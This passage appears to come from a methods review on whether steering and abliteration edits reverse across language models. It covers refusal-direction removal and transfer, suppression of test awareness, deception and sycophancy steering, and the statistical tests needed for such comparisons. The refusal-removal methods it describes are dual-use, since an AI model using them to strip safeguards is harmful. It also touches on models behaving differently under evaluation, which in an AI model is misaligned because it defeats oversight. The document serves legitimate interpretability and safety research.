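Any single strength can mislead, even on a good scale. In bamdad's test, the formality effect in Qwen2.5-7B peaked at a relative strength of about 0.05 and then reversed as the text fell apart. In Llama-3.1-8B it kept growing up to about 0.2. Someone who compared the two models at 0.2 might have reported a reversal, although the direction raised formality in both at lower strengths. (Why these curves bend is a question about what happens inside the network.)

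Researchers should therefore measure the edit's effect in each model across a range of negative and positive strengths. Raj uses nine values from −2 to 2, including zero, and converts them to relative strengths. At each strength, researchers should measure the outcome, whether the text is still coherent, and how much predictions on neutral text change. They should determine the sign of the effect from the strengths around zero at which both models still write normally.

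Negative strengths are useful because an effect that depends on the direction should usually reverse when the direction is subtracted instead of added. If adding and subtracting it both raise the outcome, as suppressing and promoting test awareness did in Qwen3, the disturbance itself may be responsible. In that case, the model's result can't count as clear evidence that the edit has opposite effects in different models.

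Ablation has no strength setting, but a researcher can create one by removing only a share β of the component:

h′ = h − β (r̂·h) r̂

The equivalent edit to the weights is W′ = W − β r̂ r̂ᵀ W, which makes each block write a fraction 1 − β of its usual component along r̂. Plotting Gemma's confidence against β would show whether abliteration lowers it steadily or only once most of the refusal direction is gone.

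Random directions of equal length show how much of an effect comes from changing the model's activations by that amount in any direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used ten of them at every strength. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses and may disturb it less than a real direction of the same length. Raj adds two harder tests. One computes the direction after shuffling the labels, and the other uses directions that change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount as the real one. The real directions did substantially better than all three kinds of control.

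Random directions are an especially weak control for ablation. In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a typical activation's component along a random direction is only about 1/√4096, or 1.6 percent, of the activation's length, so ablating that direction removes almost nothing. Directions computed from shuffled labels are probably better controls, because they tend to lie along directions in which the activations vary.

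### Carrying a direction through a learned map

Refitting shows whether a recipe works in a second model. Armstrong and colleagues instead tested whether a direction found in one model, the source, also works in another, the target. They used 11 chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as a source for each of the other ten, which gives 110 pairs.

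For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models and recorded the residual stream at the last token, usually at half depth for refusal. They scaled each activation to length 1. Let X be a matrix with one row per prompt containing the source's activations, and Y the same for the target, both with their averages subtracted. The map is the matrix W that makes

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the squared error in predicting the target's activations from the source's. The second is a penalty on large entries in W, which makes the map less likely to fit coincidences in the training prompts. This method is called ridge regression, and its solution is

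W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

To choose λ, they predicted each prompt's activation using a map fitted on all the other prompts, and picked the value with the smallest error. Carrying a direction between models then takes two steps, multiplying it by W and scaling the result to length 1. The averages cancel out because a direction is a difference between two activations.

The map never uses labels. Its basic version comes from 5,400 ordinary questions in nine domains, including mathematics and law. An extended version adds 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, not marked as either. The refusal direction comes from a separate set of prompts, which only the source model has to process.

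Armstrong and colleagues added the carried direction to the target at every token position and counted how many of 64 harmless prompts it refused. The controls were a random direction, a random direction perpendicular to the target's own refusal direction, and a random source direction carried through the same map. The table shows the share of harmless prompts refused, with edit strengths given relative to the target's typical activation length.

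| Strength | Target's own direction | Carried, map from ordinary questions | Carried, relevant prompts added | Random direction carried from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 7% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 21% | 28% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 66% | 45% | 67% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 62% | 80% | 4% |
| 1.2 | 74% | 53% | 67% | 2% |

Recovery is the effect of the carried direction as a share of the effect of the target's own:

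R = (E carried − E₀) / (E own − E₀)

Here E is the outcome with the edit and E₀ is the outcome without it. At a strength of 0.4, the target's own direction raises refusals by 64 points and the direction carried over with the basic map raises them by 43, so R = 43/64, or 67 percent.

For each target, the main results use the lowest of five strengths at which the target's own direction made it refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. The results also cover two tools that only read activations. One scores possible answers to a question by how correct they look, and the other detects whether a review is positive.

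| Recovery (95% interval) | Map from ordinary questions | Relevant prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the refusal direction | 54% (37 to 70) | 102% (99 to 106) |
| Ablating the refusal direction | 71% (53 to 92) | 82% (62 to 102) |
| Choosing answers, science questions | 16% (−23 to 46) | 88% (66 to 101) |
| Choosing answers, TruthfulQA | 77% (69 to 85) | 98% (97 to 100) |

The controls recovered at most 1 percent of the effect of adding the refusal direction. Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise average recovery to 102 percent, although the weakest of 500 runs reached 44 percent. Once the map included relevant prompts, model family and size made little difference to refusal. For example, the direction from the smallest Llama steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 101 percent of full effect.

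For refusal, the target's own direction, computed from the same 16 prompts of each kind, recovers 97 percent, so transferring a direction from another model saves no work. The transfer result is more interesting as evidence that the models represent refusal in corresponding ways, at least up to a linear map.

### Coverage

The ordinary questions transferred so little because they hardly vary along the refusal direction. A map can only learn how two models correspond along directions in which its training activations differ. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score. If δ is the source's direction before scaling,

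c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the refusal direction is (3, 4), and λ = 1. The training activations vary only along the first coordinate, where their squared deviations add up to 99. S then multiplies the first coordinate by 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99 and the second by 0. The direction becomes (2.97, 0), which has length 2.97 instead of 5, so c = 0.59. Even if the two models were identical, the carried direction would point 53 degrees away from the right one.

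If we add harmful and harmless prompts that vary just as much along the second coordinate, S multiplies both coordinates by 0.99, the direction becomes (2.97, 3.96), and c = 0.99. The direction has shrunk slightly but points exactly the right way, and scaling it to length 1 corrects the shrinkage.

Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 had an average recovery of 99 percent, compared with 4 percent for those below 0.8. Average coverage was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the relevant prompts. Researchers can compute coverage before they steer anything, because it requires no labels from the target. If a transfer fails and coverage is low, the failure is evidence about the map's training data, but little evidence about whether the models differ.

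High coverage doesn't guarantee success, because the two models might not correspond linearly along that direction. Among pairs that used the same basic map, coverage also didn't predict which would transfer refusal best.

### Earlier transfer studies

Coverage helps explain several earlier results. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for refusal and for removing hidden triggers between models with up to 3 billion parameters. They trained each map on data from the task, which would have provided good coverage. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text and recovered 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect for truthfulness and sentiment. Their maps also predicted activations less accurately on texts about the steered concept than on neutral texts.

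*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred vectors for individual languages between two sizes of Gemma 2. For Bulgarian, the smaller model's own vector reached 31 percent accuracy, while the transferred vector reached 1 percent. Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better, as one would expect if the map between the models had been trained on too little text in the rarer languages.

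The least encouraging result comes from *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Four small models from different families were trained on insecure code and then began inserting code into answers where it didn't belong. Subtracting a model's own direction for this change reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Subtracting a direction mapped from another model with ridge regression clearly reduced the number in only 6 of 12 model pairs, by 13 to 46.

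But in all six pairs, at least one control direction of the same length produced half or more of that reduction. Syed concludes that random and perpendicular directions work about as well as carried ones, and that the carried directions therefore suppress the behaviour by disrupting the model in general. This may overstate the result, because the paper reports only whether each control reached half the effect, and in one pair the perpendicular direction didn't.

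Low coverage can't fully explain this result, since it would make carried directions weak without making random ones strong. A mismatch in strength seems more likely. When Syed tested Llama's own direction, random directions of equal length changed the count by at most 2. In the test of the direction carried from Qwen to Llama, a random direction reduced the count by at least 23. Both tests edited Llama, so the main difference was probably length. A map can stretch a vector, and Syed didn't rescale the carried directions. If they were far too long, any direction of that length might have disrupted Llama. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this by applying every direction at the same strength as the target model's own direction.

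Syed's results also show why the control needs more than one random direction. For Gemma's own direction, the random control failed with the default random seed and passed with three others.

Agarwal (2026) carried directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. As *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarizes the results, steering succeeded in 71.0 percent of cases with carried directions and 68.0 percent with the target model's own, against a baseline of 65.7 percent. The advantage of carried directions was not statistically significant. Agarwal used the best positive strength for each pair, so a direction that worked only when reversed would have counted as a failure. Agarwal also found that transfer gets worse below about 1.7 billion parameters, but Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest target models recovered 97 and 102 percent of the refusal effect.

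Results within model families look more favourable in two studies, though both have caveats. Bonás and colleagues transferred directions for unsafe tool use to larger models, using maps fitted only on harmless prompts. Those prompts also involved tools, which may have provided enough coverage. *VERS* used a direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to shorten reasoning in larger Qwen3 models. But it chose each model's edit strength to bring the savings as close as possible to the small model's 48.8 percent, so the similar savings across sizes partly result from that choice.

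### What recovery leaves out

Recovery compares two directions within the target model, so it can't show whether an edit has the same effect in the source and target models.

Suppose someone transfers Qwen's refusal direction to Gemma, ablates it there, and finds that stated confidence falls by 0.008, the same change that Gemma's own abliteration produced. Recovery would be −0.008/−0.008, or 100 percent, so the transfer would count as a complete success. But abliteration raised stated confidence in Qwen by 0.109, so the side effect would still have opposite signs in the two models.

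Phi-3-mini is a real example of a faithfully copied failure. Ablating its own refusal direction leaves 13 percent of harmful prompts refused when the direction is computed from raw activations, but 81 percent when it is computed from activations scaled to length 1, so the second direction barely works. Directions carried from other models are also computed from activations scaled to length 1, and adding relevant prompts to the map made them match the faulty direction more closely. Recovery fell from 21–69 percent, depending on the source, to 4–13 percent.

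The study's rules for including models would also have excluded any model whose own direction had the opposite of its intended effect. A model counted as a target for refusal only if its own direction raised refusals by at least 30 points. On the science questions, Llama-3.2-1B chose the right answer slightly less often with its own direction than without it (34 against 37 percent), so the analysis left it out. These rules make sense for measuring transfer, because recovery is meaningless if the target's own direction doesn't work. But because of them, the high averages don't show how often directions work backwards.

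Armstrong and colleagues also tested only intended effects. They steered with the refusal direction at positive strengths and counted refusals. They did not steer with the other two tools. The known reversals are in side effects, where recovery could be high, low or unstable. With an effect as small as Gemma's 0.008, an error of 0.004 would change recovery by 50 percentage points.

A transfer study would be more informative about reversals if it reported the signed effects, including side effects, in both models. For abliteration, a useful experiment would ablate each model's own direction and, separately, the direction transferred from the other model, in both Gemma and Qwen, and measure confidence each time. If confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen whichever direction was used, the reversal would probably be due to how each model responds to losing the direction. If the sign instead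 depended on which model the direction came from, the two recipes had probably found different directions.

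## Ruling out errors of measurement and software

Even when two edits are comparable, a fault in the files, the software or the scoring can make two models seem to respond in opposite ways. The checks below start with the files because a fault there spoils every later measurement. They apply to each model both with and without the edit.

### Files and the rendered prompt

An edited model should differ from its original only in the weights that the edit was supposed to change. In a pilot for the forecasting study, Fafuła used a pair of models that also differed in the program, or quantizer, that had compressed their weights to 4-bit numbers. The pilot's main finding was that abliteration removes doubt, because low-confidence answers disappeared. This finding did not hold when Fafuła switched to the publishers' uncompressed files, where low-confidence answers became more common in abliterated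 Gemma.

One symptom of the problem was that the five repetitions of a decision disagreed 45 percent of the time in the pilot, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the final study. Fafuła attributes part of this instability to the pilot's more complicated prompt, so the quantizers may not fully explain it.

For the final study, Fafuła computed a hash of every weight file, configuration file, tokenizer and chat template. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file does. A chat template arranges the messages of a conversation into the single text that a model reads. The abliterated Gemma came with an older template than the original Gemma. The older template mishandled the message format, so the system prompt reached the model wrapped in programming brackets, with the characters "\n" in place of line breaks.

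The software gave no warning, but it logged the number of tokens in each request. A model and its edited copy split text into tokens in the same way, so the same prompt should produce the same count in both. Brackets and stray characters add tokens, so the counts revealed the template error. In Qwen, the counts matched for all 1,080 combinations of company and week, even though the edited copy's template file also differed from the original's.

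The error garbled every prompt to the edited Gemma and none to the original. The difference between the two models therefore combined the effects of the edit and the garbling, and no later analysis could reliably separate them. Fafuła discarded the whole run, made the edited model use the original's template, and collected all 5,400 decisions again. The rise in optimistic bets on large companies was larger in the clean run, at 14.3 points, so the garbling probably did affect the first result. Because the error affected only one model family, it could have created or hidden a difference between families.

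The comparison should stop if any token counts don't match, or if the files differ in a way the edit doesn't explain. Two different texts can have the same number of tokens, so comparing the token sequences themselves is safer.

### Numerical precision

Computers round numbers more coarsely in float16 and bfloat16, which use 16 bits per number, than in float32, which uses 32. Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same model on the same questions in all three formats and labelled each reply, for example as switching to a wrong answer or holding firm. The bfloat16 labels matched the float32 labels in 88.4 percent of cases, and the float16 labels matched in 89.6 percent. Aamir and Bin Adil had required 95 percent in advance, so they ran the whole study in float32.

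Rounding can change so many labels because a model writes one token at a time. If two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and that changes the rest of the reply. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect by changing only the batch size, the number of prompts a model processes together. Batch size affects rounding because it changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In bfloat16, the first token changed for 2.1 percent of texts, and by the twentieth token the two runs had diverged for 25 percent. In float32, none of the 5,610 texts per model diverged.

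A number format can also fail completely in one family. Float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and the activations of Gemma-3-4B exceed that limit. In Khatri's tests this turned most of the model's stored values into "not a number", while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B ran normally. Using float16 in all three models for consistency would therefore have compared two working models with a broken one.

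When one label in ten changes, the measured rate can move by anywhere from zero to ten points, depending on the direction of the changes. If 100 of 1,000 labels change and each is equally likely to change in either direction, the rate typically moves by about one point. If they all change in the same direction, it moves by ten. Aamir and Bin Adil report how many labels changed but not in which direction, so their result shows that precision could matter for an effect of a few points, but it doesn't show that precision would reverse one.

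To check for numerical error, researchers can measure the edit's effect in each model at two numerical precisions. If the effect changes sign in either model, they should stop the comparison. Many large models need too much memory to run in float32, so researchers can instead repeat the measurement with several batch sizes and see how much the effect varies. The edited and unedited versions of a model should always use the same numerical format.

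### What counts as the outcome

A model that gives up a correct answer can either switch to a wrong one or withdraw its answer without giving another. Aamir and Bin Adil found that the result of a comparison can reverse depending on how withdrawn answers are handled. Their example compares two kinds of user pushback in an unedited model, not an edited model with the original model.

They tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B gives up correct answers more readily after an emotional objection or a plain one. When they counted only switches to a wrong answer, only the emotional objection caused a switch on 15 questions, and only the plain one did on 37. The odds ratio is 15/37 = 0.41, so the plain objection was clearly more effective. When they also counted withdrawn answers as failures, the direction reversed and the ratio became 1.47, though this result could easily be chance (p = 0.079). In Qwen2.5-7B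 and Llama-3.1-8B, the direction was the same with both ways of counting.

Many apparent withdrawals only rejected the user's premise. When a user claimed that the model's friends disagreed with it, for example, models replied that they had no friends. Such replies made up 50 to 99 percent of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.

An edit can also cause a measurement error by changing how a model phrases the same behaviour. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), ablating 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B mostly replaced "I'm unable to assist" with statements that the request was illegal and unethical. The model still refused, but counting stock refusal phrases would have shown a large drop in refusals.

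Searching a reply for the correct answer can mislead too. "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, but the model has abandoned it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports that this kind of search put the rate at which models gave in about 18 points too low for a Qwen model and 24 points too low for a Llama model. The same study used a language model as a judge, and the program that read its verdicts at first searched for "CORRECT". "INCORRECT" contains that word, so the program counted every wrong answer as right. The error became obvious when a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 100 percent on trivia.

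Researchers should define the categories before they see the results, check for impossible totals, and read a sample of replies from all four versions. If the sign of an effect depends on how they count an ambiguous category, they shouldn't claim a reversal in the combined outcome, but they can still compare the categories separately.

### The software that runs the model

Ablating a direction while a model runs requires software that can change activations at every layer. This research software is usually separate from the faster engines people use to generate text. Using the same weights and float32 precision in both, Aamir and Bin Adil found that Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition loops in 13 percent of episodes in the research software but in under 1 percent in the fast engine. They saw no such problem in Qwen2.5-7B.

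The researchers ran both the edited and unedited models in the research software, where loops occurred in 94 episodes with the edit and 94 without it. If they had run the unedited models in the fast engine instead, they would have wrongly blamed the edit for the loops, an error that would have affected only Llama. The loops don't bias the comparison much because they were equally common with and without the edit, but they may shrink the measured effect, since the edit can hardly change a reply that has become a loop. The loops also mean that the tested Llama behaves differently from the version most people use.

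Researchers can easily check for software effects by running the research software with an edit of strength zero and comparing the results with those of the ordinary engine. If the results differ noticeably, the edited and unedited versions must both run in the same software. Researchers should stop any comparison that mixes engines. They should also pause a comparison if loops are much more common in one version than in the other, at least until they know whether the edit or the software causes the loops.

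### Stability of the direction

bamdad steered Mistral-7B toward and away from formality and saw almost no change at any strength. This looked like a model that resists the edit, but the direction was the unstable one whose refits disagreed even in sign, with cosines from −0.81 to 0.69. Each refit used a random 70 percent of the 69 pairs of prompts.

A shortage of prompts can't be the whole explanation, because with the same share of its data Mistral's sentiment direction was stable (0.95) and changed the model's output as intended. bamdad's claim that more data couldn't have fixed the formality direction seems too confident. Qwen2.5-7B's formality direction improved from 0.64 to 0.97 when the subsets grew from 70 to 90 percent, and bamdad reports no 90 percent result for Mistral. The fitting method may also be partly responsible, because v and −v are equally valid results under it. A cosine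 of −0.81 is roughly what one would expect if two refits found similar lines with opposite orientations.

Three cosines are few, so it is better to refit the direction at least ten times in each model, with the same code at the same layer, and compare every pair of results. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that in models with residual streams of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between random directions average zero with a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.020. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be far from random, but it wouldn't make a direction stable enough to determine the sign of an effect.

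Overlapping subsets make a direction look more stable than it is. Two random 70 percent subsets share about 70 percent of their prompts, so comparing directions from two separate halves is a stricter test. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions from 100 pairs of prompts usually had a cosine above 0.9 with a direction from 500 pairs, and those from 150 pairs usually exceeded 0.95. These figures are somewhat too high because the smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, but they still suggest that 69 pairs may be too few.

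A stable direction can also represent the wrong thing, or nothing useful. In a pilot for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, a direction computed from 52 replies to 13 questions seemed to distinguish giving in from holding firm, scoring 0.81. It scored 0.53, close to chance, on questions that weren't used to compute it. With 1,536 activation coordinates and so few examples, a difference of means can separate the examples it was computed from under almost any labelling. Researchers should therefore test the direction on new prompts, and repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels to see what score it produces by chance.

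Automated editing tools add variation because they search over many settings and can select different ones on each run. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) used such a tool to remove refusal from five pairs of older and newer models, with two classes of method. After allowing for variation between runs, Young found a clear difference between the older and newer model in only one of the ten comparisons.

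Researchers should stop the comparison if the cosines between refits are negative in either model, because the edit then has no consistent direction. If the cosines are positive but low, researchers can apply each refitted direction and measure the effect. They should stop if the sign of the effect varies between refits.

### Floors and ceilings

An edit can't raise a score that is already at its maximum. Text from bamdad's unedited Mistral scored 4.83 for formality on a scale from 0 to 5, so even a perfect direction could hardly have raised it. When bamdad steered toward less formal text, the score had plenty of room to fall but didn't change. Only that result suggested that something was wrong with the direction.

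In Fafuła's study, abliteration made Qwen choose the one-week horizon 42 percentage points less often, but made Gemma choose it only 0.24 points less often. Gemma's share could have fallen as Qwen's did, so Fafuła isn't quite right to say that Gemma had no room to move because it chose one week nearly 100 percent of the time. But a model with such a strong preference needs a much larger push to change its answer. Comparing log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of percentages allows for this. Qwen's share fell from about 95 to 55 percent, and the same change in log-odds would take Gemma only from 99.9 to 98.5 percent. Gemma did respond less than Qwen, but the difference was much smaller than the factor of 175 between the changes in percentage points.

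General damage to the models can also produce a reversal when one model starts near the floor and the other near the ceiling. Suppose one model shows a behaviour 2 percent of the time and another 98 percent, and an edit makes 10 percent of each model's answers random, with a 50 percent chance of showing the behaviour. The first model's rate rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 percent, and the second's falls to 93.2 percent. The rates move 4.8 points in opposite directions, although the edit damaged both models in the same way and had no specific effect on the behaviour.

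When a score is near its minimum, even the sign of a single model's response can be hard to interpret. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B away from deception on transcripts that contained none. They measured how strongly the steered model judged a transcript to be deceptive. On one set of transcripts, this score rose under strong steering both toward deception and away from it.

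The comparison should stop if either unedited model scores so close to an end of the scale that its score couldn't change as the other model's does. New prompts that bring both scores nearer the middle may solve the problem. If the models start on opposite sides of the middle, edits along random directions are an essential control. If those edits also have opposite effects in the two models, that is a reason to stop.

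### Incoherent output

Bajwa and Poesio also steered the same model toward sycophancy, using a difference of means. At one strength, a language model acting as judge rated the replies 9.71 out of 10 for sycophancy, up from about 1, but only 2.88 for coherence. At half that strength the text was coherent but no more sycophantic than before, and at double the strength it was completely incoherent. The steering therefore appeared to work only at a strength where the text was already losing coherence. The judge could easily have given a high sycophancy score to garbled text that repeated a user's false claim. However, each average covers just 24 replies, and some of them may have been truly sycophantic.

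bamdad found a cruder example. At one early layer of Mistral, steering seemed to raise formality by 15.6, which should be impossible on a scale from 0 to 5. The text was repetitive nonsense.

Some studies guard against this by combining behaviour and quality in one score. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) counts a steered reply as a success only if it shows the intended behaviour and is coherent. Yang and colleagues combine ratings for the target concept, relevance and fluency, and set the total to zero if any rating is zero. These scores are useful for choosing a steering method, but they can give the wrong sign. Suppose 20 in 100 replies show a behaviour before an edit, all of them coherent, and 40 show it afterwards, but only 15 of those are coherent. The combined score falls from 20 to 15 although the behaviour became twice as common. Researchers making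 claims about signs should therefore report behaviour and coherence separately.

Researchers should also repeat the analysis without the degenerate texts. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) ablated features related to storytelling, which raised the share of degenerate texts from 2.1 to 12.7 percent in a Gemma model and from 8.1 to 14.1 percent in a Llama model. Removing every prompt with a degenerate text from the comparison changed the effects by at most 0.11 on a five-point scale, so degenerate texts didn't explain them. One weakness of this check is that the edit determines which prompts remain, and they may be different kinds of prompts in each model. The check is most convincing when the results with and without the degenerate texts agree, as they do here.

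Researchers can most easily defend a limit on lost coherence if they set it in advance. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses only steering strengths that keep at least 90 percent of the unsteered model's coherence. If the effects have opposite signs only beyond such a limit, or only when the broken replies are included, researchers should stop the comparison.

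### Judges that make different errors in different models

Language models now do much of the scoring in this field, and they make mistakes. Let θ be the true share of replies that show a behaviour. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of those replies that it labels correctly, and q₀ its specificity, the share of the other replies that it labels correctly. The share of replies that the judge says show the behaviour is then, on average,

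p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating q₁ and q₀ from replies that people have also labelled, and solving for the true share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

The denominator, J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If the judge is equally accurate before and after an edit, subtracting the two versions of the first equation gives

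judged effect = J × true effect

A judge that is better than chance makes an effect look smaller but doesn't change its sign, even if J differs between the two models. The judge can produce a false reversal only if the edit changes the judge's accuracy. Suppose an edit lowers harmful compliance from 30 to 26 percent, and the judge starts with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. If the edited model's refusals are harder to recognize and specificity drops to 0.8, the judged rate rises from 34 to 38.2 percent.

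The judge's accuracy does vary this much between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval well below zero. Correcting both models with the same estimates of q₁ and q₀ increased the error to 33 points. Separate estimates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler compared two different models, but the same thing can happen when comparing a model before and after an edit, if the edit changes how the model writes.

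Counting refusal phrases has similar problems. Across the edited and unedited models in Young's study, phrase counts were close to a judging model's results on average, but for a typical model the two differed by 7 points. Average agreement across models is therefore weak evidence that phrase counts are accurate for the two particular models being compared.

Researchers often check a judge on only some of their models. Aamir and Bin Adil compared their judge with one author's labels for 200 replies and found 81 percent agreement. The replies came from two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, while their main results concern models with 7 billion or more.

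It is better to label replies from all four versions by hand, without knowing which version produced them. This can take many labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, about 200 labelled replies are enough to estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points either way. An effect is the difference between two such rates, so its margin would be about 7 points, and checking all four versions would take about 800 labels. Most of this work can be avoided by using an objective outcome, such as whether the model called a tool.

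If J is close to zero for any of the four versions, the judge's scores can't support a comparison. The same is true if the judge is clearly more accurate before the edit than after it and the corrected effect could have either sign.

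## Testing whether the effects differ in sign

If an edit does nothing in either of two models, independent estimates of its effect will still have opposite signs about half the time. A claim of reversal therefore needs a statistical test, and the right test depends on which of three questions it has to answer:

- Do the two effects differ?
- Do they have opposite signs?
- Are both large enough to matter?

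Effects of +20 and +5 points, for example, differ but aren't a reversal.

Medical statisticians call opposite effects in two groups a qualitative interaction. An example in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (Zhao, Small and Su, 2017) is the drug tranexamic acid, which makes injured people less likely to bleed to death if they receive it within three hours of being injured, but more likely if they receive it later.

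Researchers often infer that an effect differs in sign between two models because it is statistically significant in one and not in the other. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, warn that this produces very many false claims of different signs. If an edit has exactly the same effect in two models, and each experiment has a 50 percent chance of detecting it, exactly one of the two results will be significant half the time.

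### The Gail–Simon test

The calculations use each effect's standard error, s, which measures how much the estimate would vary across repeats of the experiment. A 95 percent interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so s is roughly the interval's width divided by 3.92. The z-score is the estimate divided by s.

To test whether two independent effects e₁ and e₂ differ, compute

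z = (e₁ − e₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. This test can't establish a reversal, because two positive effects can also differ.

Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published the standard test for opposite signs in 1985. For two independent estimates, it works as follows:

1. If the estimates have the same sign, stop, because there is no evidence of a reversal.
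2. If they have opposite signs, square both z-scores and take the smaller square.
3. Claim a reversal at the 5 percent level if that number exceeds 2.71.

The threshold of 2.71 is the square of 1.645, so both effects must be more than 1.645 standard errors from zero, on opposite sides. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) explains the smaller squared z-score as the squared distance to the nearest pair that isn't a reversal. If the z-scores are −3 and +2, that pair is −3 and 0, which is 2 away. The test's p-value is the ordinary one-sided p-value of the weaker effect.

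The threshold is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because a false reversal is most likely when one effect is large and the other is exactly zero. If the large effect is positive, a false reversal requires the other estimate to fall more than 1.645 standard errors below zero, which happens only 5 percent of the time.

If both effects are zero, the false alarm rate is much lower, at about 0.5 percent, but the test also misses many small reversals. It has an 80 percent chance of detecting a reversal when both true effects are about 2.9 standard errors from zero. If a behaviour occurs at a rate near 50 percent in two models, and an edit raises it by 5 points in one and lowers it by 5 points in the other, an 80 percent chance requires about 1,700 independent prompts for each version of each model.

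A stricter version of the test accounts for the smallest effect that matters, d. It subtracts d from the absolute size of each effect before dividing by that effect's standard error, and requires both results to exceed 1.645. Passing means that both effects are larger than d in size and have opposite signs.

### When the estimates are correlated

Researchers often run the same prompts through both models, so the two estimates may not be independent. An unusual batch of prompts might raise both estimates, or raise one and lower the other. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, show that this rarely matters, because the threshold of 1.645 remains valid at the 5 percent level for any correlation between the estimates above about −0.75. For stronger negative correlations, the threshold has to rise, approaching 1.96 as the correlation approaches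 −1. Researchers who don't know the correlation can use 1.96.

Miller and colleagues also examine a popular alternative: resampling the data many times and claiming a reversal if the two effects have the same sign in fewer than 5 percent of the resamples. This method is valid if the estimates are uncorrelated, but it detects fewer reversals than the simple test. If the estimates are correlated, the resampling method's false alarm rate can be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

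Some tests can detect small reversals better than the simple test, but Miller and colleagues advise against using them. Their version would detect a reversal at z-scores of +0.01 and −0.01 but not at +1.0 and −1.1. They prove that, for most correlations, any valid test that detects more reversals than the simple one must sometimes stop detecting a reversal when the estimates move further from zero.

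### Three published comparisons

The table applies these tests to the three main cases. Its numbers are calculated from published percentages and intervals, and the papers do not report them directly. The last column gives the largest d at which the evidence still supports a reversal.

| Comparison | z-scores | z for the difference | Smaller square | p for opposite signs | Largest d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
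| Abliteration and confidence: Gemma, Qwen | −7.84, +18.6 | 19.6 | 61 | below 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| Capitulation ablation: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | −2.65, +0.81 | 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.21 | none |
| Suppressed test awareness, real tasks: QwQ, Qwen3 | −1.37, +4.18 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.085 | none |
| Suppressed test awareness, hypothetical tasks: QwQ, Qwen3 | −3.02, +5.56 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 0.001 | 7.6 points |

The effects differ in all four rows, but only the first and last are clear reversals.

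**Confidence after abliteration.** Gemma's interval runs from −0.010 to −0.006, so its standard error is 0.004/3.92 = 0.00102 and its z-score is −0.008/0.00102 = −7.84. Fafuła rounds to three decimals, so the z-score from unrounded figures could be anywhere from about −6 to −11, but even −6 is far beyond −1.96. The two models' estimates may be correlated because both models saw the same companies in the same weeks.

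The evidence for a reversal is weaker if an effect must be larger than some minimum size d to matter. With d = 0.005, Gemma's adjusted z-score is (0.008 − 0.005)/0.00102 = 2.9, so the evidence still supports a reversal. With d = 0.02, Gemma's whole interval lies between −d and d, so its change is negligible.

The capitulation ablation's effects of −4.8 points in Qwen and +1.4 in Llama very probably differ, but the Llama effect is less than one standard error from zero, so the rise could easily be chance. If the true effect in Llama is a rise of 1.4 points, the experiment would need about 740 questions instead of 177 for the Llama z-score to reach 1.645.

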